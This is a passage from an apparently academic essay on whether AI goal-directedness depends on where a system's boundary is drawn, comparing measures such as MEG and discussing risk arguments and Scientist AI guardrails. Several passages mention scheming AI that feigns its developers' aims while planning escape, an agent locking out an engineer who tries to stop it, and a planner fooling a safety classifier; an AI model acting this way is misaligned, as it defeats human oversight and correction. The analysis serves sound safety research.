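The boundary can also move in time, to include the process that produced a system. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will still turn the heater on when the room is cold, making the room colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat. The thermostat together with its design process does adapt, so the combination counts as an agent.

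Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The policy is frozen after training and will generally not adapt if its actions start to have different effects. Retraining in the changed environment would produce a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent even though the trained policy usually does not. They think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them, and that a search for goal-directed behaviour should often include that process.

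The definition's implications for a language model are less clear. Its weights are frozen during use, like the policy's, but it can read in its prompt that a command now has a different effect, and may then choose another. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because people would adapt if told about such a change. A language model that reliably does the same could reasonably be counted as an agent, even without its training process.

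Some researchers doubt that the procedure can settle such cases. In the comments on a forum post by zac_kenton (2022), also titled *Discovering Agents*, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and suspected such questions have no objectively right answer. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replied that evolution in another kind of world would have given people another reflex. He therefore traced the reflex to a decision by evolution, much as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He hoped to distinguish these cases from "proper agents", which can adapt without being redesigned or retrained. Kenton expected that grouping variables more coarsely would change the number of agents but not whether there were any, though he had no results to show this.

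Even if everyone agreed to consider the thermostat alone, it would remain a borderline case. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) calculates the probability that a system is an agent by comparing two explanations of its behaviour. One treats the system as a device that maps inputs to outputs, and the other treats it as an agent that pursues a goal. For a thermostat, "if the temperature is too low, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting", so neither explanation is clearly better. The paper assumes from the start that the system has a clear boundary, so this uncertainty does not come from the question of whether to include the thermostat's designers.

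### Separating boundary, target and situation

A goal-directedness score can change without any change to the machinery if we change the boundary, the target or the situations in which we observe the system. Discussions often don't separate these. MacDermott and colleagues discuss decision variables and target variables under one heading, and the frame that Abel and colleagues describe includes the boundary and several other choices. When Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese at all, they are asking about the target, and agreeing on the boundary between the mouse and the grid would not settle that question.

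The server example allows us to change one at a time, starting from the model and checker's score of 0.455 for restoring the server.

Moving the boundary inwards to the model reduces the score to 0.020. If we keep the original boundary but change the target to whether the server keeps its backup, the score is 0, because the system sends whichever command is right, and in half of all cases that command deletes the backup. If we keep the original boundary and target but give the system only unfamiliar faults, the model's proposals are no better than coin flips. The checker still finds a right command 87.5% of the time, and the score is 0.316, compared with 0 for the model alone.

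*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* gives a real example of dependence on the situation. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, had to walk to a goal square on a grid that it could see in full. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on the largest. The share fell from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in the densest mazes. The model, the harness and the goal were the same throughout. These figures are not MEG scores, but they show that the goal predicts the moves less well in a maze than on an open grid. Rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal had no statistically significant effect.

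MEG depends only on behaviour in the situations the system actually meets, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that this can make the score unstable. If two policies differ only in their first move, but that move leads them into different parts of the environment, they will face different choices from then on, and their scores can differ by any amount. A system can also seem to pursue one goal because that goal usually coincides with the real one. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the environment might tell the two apart, since the real goal should still predict the system's behaviour after the change.

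More work can reduce two of these dependences. An analyst who is unsure of the target can test many targets and search over utility functions, as MacDermott and colleagues did in the cliff experiment. If the situations are unrepresentative, the analyst can test the system in more of them. Further testing would not reduce the dependence on the boundary, because it would only make the 0.020 and the 0.455 more precise. Each figure is correct for its boundary, and neither calculation gives a reason to prefer one boundary to the other.

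## The sceptical argument, premise by premise

The model and its checker score 0.455 together, while the model alone scores 0.020 for the same events. A sceptic could take this to mean that there is no real degree of goal-directedness to find, and that arguments about the goals of AI systems are therefore in trouble. Set out in full, the reasoning has four premises:

1. Every measure of goal-directedness gives values that vary with the boundary.
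2. The facts favour no boundary over the others, so the choice is free.
3. If something varies with a free choice, it is not a real property of the system.
4. Risk arguments need goal-directedness to be a real property of AI systems.

It would follow that the risk arguments that rely on goals lack a premise.

This argument is a reconstruction. Abel and colleagues defend parts of it, as do Rajcic and Søgaard, but neither group concludes that AI risk arguments fail. Abel and colleagues don't discuss AI risk, and Rajcic and Søgaard want a better way to check that AI systems are safe.

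Premise 1 has good support. MEG, the capability-adjusted score of Everitt and colleagues, and the agent-finding procedure of Kenton and colleagues can each give a different result when the analyst redraws the boundary or changes the variables. Any measure would probably share this dependence, since someone has to specify which system's behaviour it measures.

### Four choices behind an attribution of agency

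Abel and colleagues start from a definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, under which a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that an observer must make an arbitrary choice before applying any of these conditions.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the boundary with the familiar example of a person with a stick. For the source of action, they compare a wall with a bird. When a wrecking ball knocks a wall over, we could say that the wall falls, but the push came from the ball and its operator. A bird that flaps its wings supplies its own push. To tell such cases apart in general, an observer needs a causal model, and Abel and colleagues hold that the observer can find an agent under one plausible choice of variables and none under another.

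The triviality problem is that almost anything, even a rock, can be described as pursuing some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have that as its goal. Mathematically, a utility function that values all outcomes equally is consistent with any behaviour. The observer therefore needs a further principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and Dennett's test of usefulness is one candidate.

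A fixed policy that assigns an action to each situation looks adaptive because it responds differently to different situations. But an observer who counts only changes in the policy itself would call it non-adaptive, because it always responds to the same situation in the same way.

Abel and colleagues concede that the boundary may differ from the other three. Choosing a boundary means choosing which system to talk about, so it is natural to think that a different boundary gives us a different agent. They reply that their case doesn't rest on the boundary alone. This is a fair reply for their purposes, but the sceptical argument does rest on the boundary, so the concession matters there. If the values 0.020 and 0.455 belong to two different agents, the difference between them needs no more explanation than the difference in weight between an engine and a car.

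They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames, and a proof, to later work. They also leave open how to choose a frame, so they haven't justified the word "arbitrary". If there were a defensible principle for choosing frames, at least some choices would not be arbitrary.

### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Part of their case concerns how finely to describe a goal. The mouse might want the cheese itself, or it might only want to stop being hungry, and it might not go to the cheese if it could only eat it later. One can add a condition to any description of a goal and ask whether the system was pursuing that more specific goal all along. For example, an agent that clears the server's disk might want free space, or it might want free space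 by morning.

Experiments can separate any two such goals by creating a situation in which they would lead to different actions, but they can't separate all of them, because there is always a finer distinction left to test. Risk arguments seldom depend on the finest distinctions. If the engineer's interruption would leave the disk full all night, an agent that wants free space and an agent that wants free space by morning have the same reason to prevent it.

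Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that mutual influence makes goal-directedness computationally intractable to model. They imagine two mice on a grid, each of which can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision. The mice influence each other, so the arrows between their decisions form a loop, which the causal models behind MEG don't allow. Game theory can deal with such loops, but the analyst then has to assume that the mice are cooperating or competing. If one mouse sees the other walking away from the cheese, it also has to work out whether the other is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. The calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

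This is a serious practical problem, since deployed AI systems constantly interact with people and with each other, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to measure. Nobody can count the grains of sand on a long beach, but the beach still has a definite number of them. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves suggest that when something is hard to measure, the modelling framework may be inadequate.

On Dennett's account, several interpretations of a system can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that anyone who relies on this account has to give up objective measurement of goal-directedness. They argue that a score describes only how a system relates to the framework someone used to observe it. Treating the score as a measure of an underlying property would, in their view, bring back the idea that goals are real inner things, which Dennett's approach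 was supposed to avoid.

Dennett would not have accepted the inference, since he thought that even a tie between two interpretations could be an objective fact. His position seems better. Whether a key fits a lock depends on both the key and the lock, and people who disagree can settle the matter by trying the key. People can likewise check how well a given goal predicts a system's behaviour within a given causal model.

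Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system doesn't help identify its goals. Two systems can pursue cheese by completely different internal means, so there may be no common trace to find. Rajcic and Søgaard also report an experiment in which classifiers failed to tell from networks' weights which task the networks had learned. A goal may also lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to find cheese may be aware only of looking for something yellow.

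*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* reaches a milder practical conclusion than its title suggests. Rajcic and Søgaard don't consider the measures fundamentally misguided, and are open to using them as one tool among others, provided that people state their assumptions and apply the measures only where they fit. They would rather observe how AI systems behave in realistic simulations, including how persistently they act. Someone who worries about power-seeking AI could agree to all of this.

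### Has anyone drawn the sceptical conclusion about risk?

The closest published argument is probably in AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a blog essay about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to escape or gain power. One argument for expecting schemers is that a schemer could have almost any goal, whereas a model that does well in training without scheming needs fairly specific goals. There are therefore more possible schemers, so training should be more likely to produce one. AI Optimists mainly object that counting possibilities doesn't give their probabilities. By the same reasoning, neural networks should nearly always memorise their training examples and fail on new ones, since most functions that fit the examples do that, but in practice the networks usually generalise.

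The essay then argues against goal realism, its name for the view that an AI has an underlying goal that explains the rest of its behaviour. AI Optimists prefer goal reductionism, on which an AI learns many habits that different contexts trigger, and talk of goals is only a way of classifying the resulting behaviour. They give the example of a hospital planning system that asks a language model for many operation plans, uses a classifier to estimate how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system has an explicit internal objective, but AI Optimists doubt that it would try to reduce lawsuits in any creative or dangerous way. With enough plans to choose from, it would instead find ones that fool the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never perform the surgery.

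This is a good reason not to infer a whole system's goal from one component's objective, but it doesn't establish the sceptical conclusion. The essay is about scheming rather than all risks from goal-directed AI, and it doesn't discuss boundaries. Belrose, a co-author, later explained that the section on goal realism was a fallback for readers who still accept some form of the counting argument, so the case against scheming doesn't depend on that section.

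Goal reductionism is also compatible with considerable danger. AI Optimists accept that an AI trained on examples of goal pursuit can be usefully described as pursuing similar goals, and Carlsmith's definition of a planner requires little more than this. The disagreement is about which behaviours training will produce.

Denying that agency is a natural kind (a category that reflects how the world is divided rather than what people care about) doesn't lead to the sceptical conclusion either. Arsenic is dangerous even though poisons have little in common chemically, and whether a substance counts as one depends on who swallows it and how much.

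### Relative to a boundary, but real

According to premise 3, whatever varies with a free choice is not a real property. Velocity is a counterexample. A passenger walking towards the front of a moving train might have a speed of 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. We can use either frame, and her speed depends on which we choose, but nobody concludes that she isn't really moving relative to the ground. Everyone who measures her speed in that frame gets the same result.

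The same is true of MEG. Suppose several analysts draw the boundary around the model and its checker, and use the same decision variable, target variable and situations. Unless they make a mistake, they will all calculate 0.455, whether they consider AI dangerous or harmless.

The philosopher John Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, separates facts that hold only because people agree on them from facts that hold whatever anyone thinks. A piece of paper is a five-dollar bill only because people treat it as money, while Mount Everest has snow near its summit whether or not anyone believes it. He also separates judgments that depend on someone's attitudes, such as that Rembrandt was a better artist than Rubens, from judgments that don't, such as that Rembrandt lived in Amsterdam in 1632. Money shows that the two distinctions differ. Its existence depends on human agreement,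 but it is objectively true that the paper in Searle's pocket is a five-dollar bill, and no individual's opinion can change that.

Smith and Searle (2003), in an exchange also titled *The Construction of Social Reality*, contrast the planet Earth, which exists independently of human institutions, with Utah, which doesn't. People chose Utah's borders, and different borders would have given the state a different population density. But given the actual borders, the density depends on where people live, not on anyone's attitude to Utah. A goal-directedness score likewise depends on where people choose to draw the boundary, but once they have drawn it, their attitudes don't affect the score as they affect the ranking of Rembrandt above Rubens.

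Some critics of frame-dependence overlook this difference. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that the view of Abel and colleagues "makes agency a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". This objection works only if depending on a frame is the same as depending on somebody's point of view, but the passenger's speed depends on a frame without depending on anyone's point of view.

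Kagan and colleagues' own proposal also depends on where the boundary is drawn. It sorts systems into three classes by how they process information. The simplest systems react to their input without any memory. More complex ones transform the input more substantially and can draw on memory, but always by the same rules. In the most complex class, the system's earlier activity changes the rules themselves, and Kagan and colleagues hold that only such systems can have agency. A language model with frozen weights transforms its input by fixed rules, so it doesn't qualify by itself. But if a harness records which commands failed and rewrites the model's instructions accordingly, the model and harness together arguably qualify. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the line between a system and its environment can be fuzzy, especially when one system operates inside another, as a deployed language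 model usually does.

### Translating between boundaries

The sceptic has a better reply to the comparison with velocity, which is that physics has rules for translating between frames, while Abel and colleagues give none for agency. Anyone who knows the speed of the train can convert 5 km/h into 105 km/h, which is why we regard the two numbers as descriptions of a single motion. Without similar rules for agency, the sceptic can say, 0.020 and 0.455 are unrelated numbers.

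For the server example, there is in fact a rule. Let $s$ be the probability that the server recovers, and $b$ the probability that it would recover if the agent chose at random. If we treat the model's three proposals as one decision, both scores come from the same formula:

$$
\mathrm{MEG}=s\,\ln\frac{s}{b}+(1-s)\,\ln\frac{1-s}{1-b}
$$

Only $b$ changes between the two boundaries, so an analyst who knows $s$ and both values of $b$ can calculate either score.

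The rule is this simple because the server either recovers or doesn't, and the agent makes a single decision. For a deployment with many decisions and a complicated target, the analyst would probably have to calculate each score separately from a full causal model. The sceptic is therefore right that there is no general conversion formula like those in physics. But nobody can work out the population density of Salt Lake City from that of Utah without knowing where in the state people live, either. Both densities are still real, and they are related because where people live determines both. Similarly, the causal model of the server and the system's behaviour together determine both scores.

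In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) come closer to a general theory of translation. They ask when several agents can be treated as one, and compare a detailed causal model with a coarser model of the same arrangement. One translation converts the values of the detailed variables into values of the coarse variables, and another converts changes in the detailed rules into changes in the coarse rules. The coarse model is valid if changing the detailed model and then translating the outcome gives the same probabilities as translating the change and then applying it to the coarse model.

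Jørgensen and colleagues apply this test to the actor and critic, which Kenton and colleagues were willing to describe either as two agents or as a single agent that tries to get reward. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that Kenton and colleagues gave no argument for the single-agent description, and prove that, for a single-step version, this description is a valid abstraction of the detailed model.

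They also prove a limit on what regrouping can achieve. Suppose the rules governing a group of parts never respond to changes elsewhere in the system. If the translation into the coarse model keeps different inputs to the group distinct, the group will not become an agent in that model, except in the trivial sense that anything can be treated as an agent indifferent between all outcomes.

This only partly answers the sceptic, because it connects descriptions of agents but doesn't convert a goal-directedness score at one level into a score at another. The result can also depend on what the analyst means by rational behaviour. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents with the same goal form a collective agent if each takes account of how the other will respond, but not if each makes its best choice given what the other is doing.

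### Agency as something people grant

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, would not expect people who agreed on the boundary to agree on whether the system has agency. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency arises in social interaction, when people treat something as an agent, and that it can change with the observer and the legal or social setting. On their view, no one can locate agency in an individual or measure it, so it is nonsensical to say that the agency of AI models is increasing.

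Timaite and Castelle's concept of agency has two dimensions, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it to accomplish something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame one's behaviour, and that one has rights and duties. They are mainly concerned with accountability. They fear that if the public comes to see AI models as agents, companies will be able to blame the models for harm the companies are responsible for.

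Timaite and Castelle may well be right about accountability. Whether a system has duties seems to depend on human agreement, like whether a piece of paper is money. They note that the authorities in California have both granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars to operate. But the arguments of Carlsmith and Ngo depend on flexibility, that is, on whether a system works out what would achieve an objective and foresees that an engineer will try to stop it, and don't require an AI to have duties or deserve blame. If such a system locks the engineer out, she is still locked out however anyone classifies it. Timaite and Castelle side with researchers who find current language models lacking in flexibility as well as accountability. Their view on flexibility could turn out to be wrong whatever people choose to call an agent, because flexibility depends on what the systems can do.

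Timaite and Castelle also criticise experiments that claim to find deception in language models. In some of these, the prompt tells the model to want a result that it can achieve only by deceiving someone. They argue that the researchers have then treated the model as an agent before the experiment begins, so the deception is no surprise. The objection is reasonable for such prompts, and is a good reason to say who supplied the goal. It is weaker when the model pursues something that nobody asked for.

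### Scores as evidence

The sceptical argument also relies on an unstated step. Premise 1 is about measures of goal-directedness, but the conclusion is about goal-directedness itself, and a measure can vary while the thing it measures stays the same.

MacDermott and colleagues use this gap when they treat MEG as a measure of evidence, so that a low score doesn't show a lack of goal-directedness. The score can change even if the analyst only replaces a two-valued target, such as whether the server is running, with a more detailed one, such as how many minutes it was down. This replacement changes how much we can learn about the system's goals from the observations, but it would be odd to think that it changes the goals themselves.

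On this reading, the two server scores are compatible. With the boundary around the model and checker, ten server failures provide on average about 4.55 nats of evidence for a goal-directed policy over random choice, or odds of about 95 to 1. The same amount of evidence takes about 225 failures when the boundary is around the model alone. An analyst can therefore still learn a lot about the model by watching for longer or by looking at its proposals directly.

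Rajcic and Søgaard could object that this brings back what they wanted to get rid of. If Dennett is right that a system has a goal to the extent that attributing the goal helps to predict its behaviour, the score doesn't seem to be evidence of any further fact, and a low score would just be low goal-directedness.

The objection has some force against how MacDermott and colleagues present their measure, since they begin with Dennett's account and then treat the score as evidence of something else. But the two can be reconciled naturally. A single score covers only particular variables in particular situations, yet it can be evidence of how well a goal would predict the system's behaviour across many other situations, including ones that an experimenter deliberately creates. We can read the score this way without supposing that a goal is stored somewhere inside the system. MacDermott and colleagues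 also think that studying a network's internal algorithms could eventually reveal which variables it is steering, and do so more reliably when circumstances change, though in 2024 they judged that field to be in its infancy.

Some dependence on the boundary remains under the evidential reading, because the 0.020 is evidence about the model, while the 0.455 is evidence about the model and checker together.

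### Do the facts favour any boundary?

Premise 2 is that the facts leave the choice of boundary open. Searle remarks in passing that causal relations set the boundaries of systems such as rivers, crystals and babies. This suggests some boundaries are better than others. A boundary around the language model and the office coffee machine would be a poor one, because neither affects the other. But causal relations connect the parts of the model, the model to its harness, and the harness to the engineer, so they don't single out one boundary as correct.

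Facts can also show that a particular grouping doesn't behave like an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much pollution to allow. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with its own preferences. Compared with assuming that nothing had changed, this method reduced the prediction error by 88.6% when the median vote decided the outcome, but increased it by 9.3% when a randomly chosen citizen decided. The borders were the same in both cases, but the voting rule affected whether treating a country as an agent was useful.

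Several boundaries will usually pass such tests, and the choice among them can depend on what the analyst wants to know. Abel and colleagues mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle for choosing a frame. A practical decision can supply a more specific one. If the company is considering replacing its language model and keeping the rest, it needs to know what the present model contributes, which is a reason to draw the boundary around the model. If it is deciding whether to let the arrangement run over a weekend while the engineer is away, it needs to know what the model and harness will do together.

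The sceptic can correctly point out that these reasons come from the company's interests and not from physics, but this only makes the choice of boundary depend on a purpose. An engineer who wants the server to look safe can report 0.020 instead of 0.455, but she can't make the model and checker together score 0.020.

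## The reply that some boundary is enough

Someone who makes the some-boundary reply can accept that goal-directedness scores vary with the boundary, and even that the choice of boundary is free, but still reject the sceptical conclusion. People who argue that AI is risky claim that something dangerous exists or will exist. One real arrangement that is highly goal-directed is enough to support that claim, even if boundaries drawn around its parts give low scores.

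Someone who claims that something in the server room is goal-directed needs only one boundary for which that is true, so the score of 0.020 for the server's language model doesn't count against the score of 0.455 for the model and its checker. Anyone who claims that nothing there is goal-directed has to rule out every boundary. Testing the parts separately isn't enough, just as testing bleach and ammonia separately wouldn't show that a mixture of them is safe, since the mixture gives off a toxic gas that neither gives off alone.

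### A text predictor in a loop

The clearest case is a language model that only predicts text. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program qualifies because it prefers winning to losing. An image classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities doesn't qualify, but it would if its developers artificially gave one class twice the weight. By this standard, a language model that has learned only to match human writing isn't goal-directed.

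Bengio and colleagues add that a harness can still use such a model in a goal-directed way. On the company's server, the harness could start a document that looks like the log of an expert administrator who wants to free disk space. The model continues the document with the command the expert would probably type. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the log and asks for another continuation. If the command failed, the model predicts a different one, because an expert would probably try something else. The loop therefore keeps trying commands until the disk has space, even though the model only predicts text.

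In decomposed agency, the goal, the knowledge, the planning and the power to act belong to separate components. This often happens without any AI. A shipowner decides to send cargo to Rotterdam, a navigator plots the course, and a helmsman turns the wheel. The navigator could plot a course to any port and needn't care which one the owner picks. An inspector who examined only the navigator would find no preference for Rotterdam, but would be wrong to conclude that the ship wasn't going there.

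### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues want to use this kind of separation to make AI safer. Their proposed Scientist AI has a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer to a question is. They argue that dangerous agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances (the ability to act in the world), and that removing any one of these should prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI is meant to have no goals and very few affordances, because it can only report its best estimate of a probability.

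They acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, deliberately or by accident, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answers, and feeding in the resulting observations. As a technical remedy, they propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks an answer if the estimated probability of harm is too high. They say that laws and international treaties are also needed.

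In a later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the boundary of their safety claim explicit. They argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous version of the Predictor, the component that estimates probabilities. Their main requirement is that training must never reward the Predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. For example, it may learn to forecast that an announcement would cause a bank run, but developers must not select it on the basis that its forecasts led to fewer bank runs.

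For the Predictor to cause the kind of harm they consider, it would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way, either across many questions or by a very large amount. They prove this bound:

$$
\Pr(\text{training yields a dangerous Predictor})\ \le\ C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}
$$

Bengio and colleagues group the possible Predictors, before any training, by how well they do on the training objective. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny because coordinated errors are rare among all possible errors, and that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is modest because training contains no signal that favours harm. The inequality is a theorem, given a condition on the training process, but the claim that both numbers are small rests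 on these less formal arguments.

The bound covers a single Predictor behind its guardrail. Bengio and colleagues put any agency the whole system needs into the surrounding code, where people can inspect it. They leave the safety of agents built on the Predictor outside the paper's scope. *AI Safety* (2026) describes such a system, in which an agentic program proposes installing a software patch, the Predictor forecasts the consequences, and explicit thresholds determine whether the installation goes ahead, waits for human approval or is replaced by a safer alternative.

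The some-boundary reply is therefore compatible with the case for Scientist AI, since both allow an agent to contain a part that isn't an agent. It can still be worth keeping the goal separate from the Predictor. A Predictor without a goal won't slant its forecasts to serve one, and an engineer can read and change a goal written into the surrounding code. But the combined system can still be dangerous, because it can use accurate forecasts to pursue a harmful goal.

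### Rocks, laptops and a twitching robot

The triviality problem is most serious for this reply. If everything is highly goal-directed within some boundary and towards some target, then we learn nothing about AI from finding that an AI system is too.

Abel and colleagues point out that an observer can credit a rock with the goal of rolling downhill. MEG doesn't exclude this. Suppose a rock sits in a tray that tips left or right with equal probability. The decision variable is the direction in which the rock rolls, and the target is whether it reaches the lower end. This has the same structure as the mouse and cheese example. Since the rock always reaches the lower end, it scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that always reaches the cheese.

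Dennett's test of predictive usefulness doesn't always help, because its result can depend on who is predicting. A comment on the forum post *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* notes that for many people without technical expertise, the best available way to model a laptop is as pursuing some goal. That can't be enough for a risk argument, since it would imply that laptops are a threat to humanity.

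Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* shows how general the problem is. Coherence arguments hold that anyone who doesn't choose as if maximising expected utility is following a strategy that another strategy sometimes beats and never does worse than. Some people infer that a superintelligent AI would look to us like a maximiser, and would therefore be dangerous. Shah replies that everything looks like a maximiser under the right utility function. Let $h$ be the history of everything that has happened so far and $a$ an action, and define

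$$
U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the system would do } a \text{ after } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

The system maximises this function whatever it does, because it earns 1 at every step and anything that behaved differently would earn less. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A". Neither seems to have a goal, and nobody can exploit either of them. An argument that infers that a system is dangerous because it maximises some utility function would therefore imply that every possible behaviour is dangerous.

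Shah also doubts that a slightly wrong utility function must lead to catastrophe. Suppose the function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe. That error could lead to a stubbed toe, but not to a catastrophe. He thinks the worry about catastrophe applies only to utility functions that are wrong about some high-level concept and lead to goal-directed behaviour.

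He is arguing against the claim that intelligence alone implies goals. He treats whether people will build goal-directed AI as a separate, empirical question, and he agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot. But his construction is just as damaging to the reply that some boundary is enough, if that reply allows any boundary and any target, because some pair will always give a high score.

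To rule out utility functions that merely copy a system's behaviour, MacDermott and colleagues mention penalising complicated functions, as well as choosing targets that exclude the system's own actions. The penalty would work against Shah's function, which may need as long a description as the behaviour itself, but not against the rock's, because "be at the lower end" is a very simple goal.

### Which boundaries count

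The some-boundary reply can escape triviality if it counts a boundary only when three conditions hold:

1. The boundary encloses something that people have built or will build.
2. The target is an outcome in the world that matters to people, and not the system's own actions.
3. The system changes its behaviour when its actions start to have different consequences.

The condition about what people build excludes arrangements that are merely possible. Someone could make a pocket calculator part of a missile's guidance system, but this doesn't make calculators dangerous. Language models with harnesses already meet the condition. Judging whether an agent built around Scientist AI will meet it requires a forecast, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) offers one. The paper accepts that AI might reach superhuman performance without being agentic, but predicts that pressure to reduce human oversight will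 favour fully autonomous agents. Bengio and colleagues (2025) also say that competition between companies and between countries selects for more agentic AI. These are reasons to expect autonomous agents, but they don't show that anyone will build one around Scientist AI.

An analyst can also go wrong with real things by picking them after seeing the results. Suppose a thousand companies each have ten server failures, and each time they toss a coin to choose between two repair commands. On average, about one company will choose correctly all ten times, and that record alone would earn the maximum score. The analyst should therefore fix the boundary before looking at the results, or test the lucky company again.

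If a goal must be about an outcome in the world, Shah's utility function doesn't count as one, because it rewards only actions. Shah says that the theorem behind the coherence arguments can be more interesting when the outcomes are states of the world, though he sees no reason to assume that an AI's utility function would be about such states. Under this requirement, that has to be established for each system. Grace (2021), who argues against Shah's view of coherence arguments, defines a goal-directed AI as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

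This condition isn't enough on its own. The twitching robot scores 0 for any target that its twitching can't affect, but suppose it stands on a carpet and slowly wears a hole in it. The owner cares about the carpet, and twitching is the single best policy for making a hole, so the robot gets the maximum score for that target. The rock would likewise get 0.69 for setting off an alarm at the lower end of the tray.

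Unlike the mouse, the robot and the rock don't adapt when the consequences of their behavior change. If twitching mended carpets, the robot would still twitch. If someone moved the alarm to the upper end of the tray, the rock would still roll to the lower end. This test comes from Kenton and colleagues, whose mouse changes direction when experimenters move the cheese. The test also needs the condition about outcomes, because if the rock's target were just to roll downhill, its movement would be the outcome and there would be no separate consequence to change.

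Abel and colleagues would object that adaptation also depends on the frame. They quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. This is true, and it is a reason to name the change and the target in advance. If we swap the effects of the two repair commands and check whether the server still recovers, everyone who runs this test on the same arrangement should get the same answer, within sampling error. We can also choose which changes to try from what a risk argument implies, for example that the system will find another route when an engineer blocks the usual one.

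*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes a stricter use of such interventions, to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise them. The some-boundary reply doesn't require such mechanisms. If an arrangement reliably finds new ways to bring about an outcome, it is goal-directed in the sense that matters here, whether or not any component stores the goal.

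The server's model and checker meet all three conditions. If the two commands swap effects on both the server and its test copy, the checker will detect the swap and send whichever proposal now works. The text predictor in its loop can pass a similar test, because the results of failed commands appear in the log it continues.

A real mouse would also pass a version of the test, although nobody built it. The same forum commenter says that a definition of goal-directedness would fail if it implied that mice are dangerous, and suggests that danger grows with the optimisation power of the best model of a system. Under the three conditions, goal-directedness is a substantive property that an arrangement could lack, but a risk argument must still show that the arrangement is capable and that its goal is harmful.

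### Replacing the model with a coin

The three conditions don't establish that the AI model is responsible for an arrangement's goal-directedness. Suppose we replace the server's language model with a fair coin. The harness tosses the coin three times, and each toss picks one of the two commands. The odds are the same as when the model faced unfamiliar faults and did no better than chance, so the server still recovers with probability 0.875. With the boundary around the coin and the checker, the score is:

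$$
0.875\,\ln\frac{0.875}{0.5}+0.125\,\ln\frac{0.125}{0.5}\approx 0.316 \text{ nats}
$$

The coin and checker score 69% as high as the model and checker, which scored 0.455. This coin arrangement is real if someone builds it, its target is the state of a server that people depend on, and it adapts when the commands swap effects. It therefore meets every condition, but it would be absurd to conclude that coins are goal-directed.

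We can also see how much the model contributes by removing the checker and letting the harness send the first proposal. The table gives the score for everything that helps choose the command.

| Source of proposals | Without the checker | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 0.316 |
| Language model | 0.020 | 0.455 |

Using the model instead of the coin adds 0.020 without the checker and 0.139 with it. (The 0.020 matches the earlier score for the model's three proposals only by coincidence.) The model's contribution therefore depends on whether the checker is present, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit. One common method, the Shapley value from game theory, averages a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. It gives the model about 17% of the 0.455 and the checker about 83%.

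The model matters even less with more proposals. With ten, the model and checker score 0.692, and the coin and checker score 0.685. The coin and checker achieve 99% of the model and checker's score, so even a perfect model could hardly improve on the coin.

The same thing happens when the boundary encloses a person. Suppose the engineer does the checker's job herself, asking for three suggestions, testing them on the copy and sending one that works. The engineer and the language model together still score 0.455, and the engineer and a coin together still score 0.316. A high score for a person using a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that the chatbot is goal-directed. If a user turns Scientist AI into an agent by carrying out its answers, and we draw the boundary around both, we may mostly be measuring the user's goal-directedness.

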